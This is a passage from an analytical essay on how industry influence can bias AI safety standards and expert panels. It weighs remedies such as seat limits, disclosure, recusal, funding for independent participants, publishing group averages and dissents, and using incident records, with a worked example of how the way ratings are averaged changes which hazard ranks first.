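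The direction of experts' errors can also indicate bias. Unbiased experts should sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate the harms that would be expensive for their employers to prevent. Suppose company staff predict how often each of 20 such harms will occur, and 15 predictions turn out too low. If errors in both directions were equally likely and independent, 15 or more low predictions would occur only about 2% of the time. But the errors may well be related, for example if the experts all misjudged the speed of AI progress. Predictions from people with no stake would provide a fairer comparison, because they would show whether everyone made the same mistake.

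Organisers can also hide information that only a biased person would use. If a panel rates audit methods without knowing which firm sells each one, its members can't favour a familiar brand. This won't work if members can easily recognise a firm's method, and it doesn't remove a general preference for audits.

The best evidence of industry influence on existing criteria is the record of how they changed. A reviewer could compare successive drafts with the comments and meetings between them, list the changes that only companies requested, and ask independent specialists whether the reasons given justified each one. This would require access to drafts and minutes, so the dispute over the European committee's transparency matters.

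### What the remedies cost

A standards body can limit each group's share of the seats. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards developers, sets a benchmark that no single interest category should hold more than a third of the seats on a body that writes safety standards, or a majority on other bodies. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, companies alone would exceed the limit for safety standards but not the one for other standards. Companies and consultancies together would exceed both. The committee would need 91 more members from other groups to bring their 78 people down to a third without removing anyone.

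There are probably not 91 qualified volunteers, and sending practitioners away instead would lose their knowledge. Someone must also decide whether a consultant counts as industry and whether buyers and sellers of AI belong in the same category. A seat limit on the European committee would not affect the votes, because the national delegations cast them.

Disclosing interests is much easier, but people do not always do it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a prominent article on AI policy did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors. Disclosure gives readers a reason to look harder, as RAND's reviewers presumably did, but readers must still work out how much the interest affected the result.

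Recusal removes a person with a conflict of interest from the decision. The consultancy Ernst & Young has staff on JTC 21 and had assessed earlier standards for the Commission. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about the firm, the Commission confirmed that it would not use the firm to assess the AI standards. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that campaigners made a similar complaint about consultancies the Commission had hired to help with the code of practice. It is fairly easy to replace a consultancy, but not to replace every AI developer on a standards committee. The Commission rejected conflict-of-interest rules for the committee because they would exclude the companies that make AI systems.

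Organisers could use partial recusal instead. A developer's security expert could explain how an attack works and answer questions, then leave before the group sets the threshold. The expert would supply facts without helping to decide what is acceptable, although their description of the facts can still make one threshold look more reasonable than another. Recusal also works mainly for financial conflicts of interest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes political and ideological conflicts as harder to identify and contain.

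Paying participants who have no corporate sponsor addresses the cost of attending. The EU gives its four funded organisations about €4.2 million a year in total for work on all standards, not just those for AI. Of this, €1.65 million goes to the small-business group, which represents part of industry. The funding seems to have some effect, since the small-business group leads the working group on risk and quality management standards and the trade union confederation leads the work on inclusiveness. But the four still lack votes, and groups that depend on a government for money may hesitate to criticise it. The 14 participants in the *AI Security Priorities* workshop were unpaid, and attending without pay costs less for someone whose employer counts the day as work.

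People outside a profession can point out criteria that its members have missed, as patients did in medical research. In the early 1990s, rheumatologists agreed on a core outcome set for rheumatoid arthritis, a minimum list of results that every trial for the condition should measure. The list included swollen joints, pain and physical function, but not fatigue. In 2002, patients joined a conference of OMERACT, the international group behind the list, and told the doctors that fatigue was a major part of the disease. OMERACT later recommended that trials measure fatigue whenever possible.

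The doctors could miss this even without a commercial motive, because they had listed what they knew how to examine and treat. A security team might similarly measure a ransomware attack by the number of locked computers, while a patient would ask how many operations the hospital postponed. Including people such as patients takes preparation as well as money, and they probably can't judge technical items such as the realism of a hacking task.

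Even with a varied panel, the largest group can determine the result. Suppose a workshop has the same mix of participants as the one for *AI Security Priorities*, and they rate two hazards from 1 to 5.

| | Theft of an AI model | Dangerous medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 7 industry participants | 5 | 3 |
| Average of 4 government participants | 3 | 4 |
| Average of 3 civil society participants | 2 | 4 |
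| Average of all 14 people | 3.79 | 3.50 |
| Average of the three groups | 3.33 | 3.67 |

Averaging the ratings of all 14 people puts model theft first, with a score of (7 × 5 + 4 × 3 + 3 × 2) ÷ 14 = 3.79. Averaging the three groups' mean ratings puts medical advice first. Neither ranking is neutral, because in the pooled average each group's influence depends on how many of its members the organisers invited, while in the group average each civil society participant counts 2.3 times as much as each industry participant. If one civil society participant had rated medical advice 1 instead of 4, the two hazards would have tied in the group average.

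The choice of groups also affects the ranking. If the organisers combined government and civil society into one group of seven, averaging that group's scores with industry's would again give 3.79 and 3.50, and model theft would return to first place. Publishing the separate averages before combining them makes the effect of this choice visible. In the example, the separate averages show that industry disagrees with everyone else, which is more useful to know than either ranking. With only three or four people in a group, though, readers may be able to guess who gave which rating.

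Publishing dissents also shows the reasons behind such differences. A minority could write a page on why it considers a threshold too lenient, and a later reviewer could check whether it was right. This would be especially useful for groups that decide by consensus, where an objection can disappear once members have reworded the text. But people may speak less freely if their employer can recognise their words. Meeting rules often protect them for this reason. The European committee's code of conduct, for example, forbids participants from revealing who said what without consent. Organisers could identify dissenters by type of employer instead of by name. Companies could also quote a published dissent when they argue against adopting the criterion, so a group that needs wide adoption may prefer to appear united.

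Incident records can be used to check the criteria without relying on anyone's opinion of the panel. OWASP's comparison of votes with incidents showed how far the two can differ. But companies hold many of the records, so an industry that wanted to keep a hazard out of the criteria could also keep the incidents private. Slow harms such as deskilling may never produce an incident report. A response team outside industry could collect reports in confidence and publish only the number of each kind, so that others could compare the counts with the criteria. The team would need funding, and companies would need a legal duty or another good reason to report to it.
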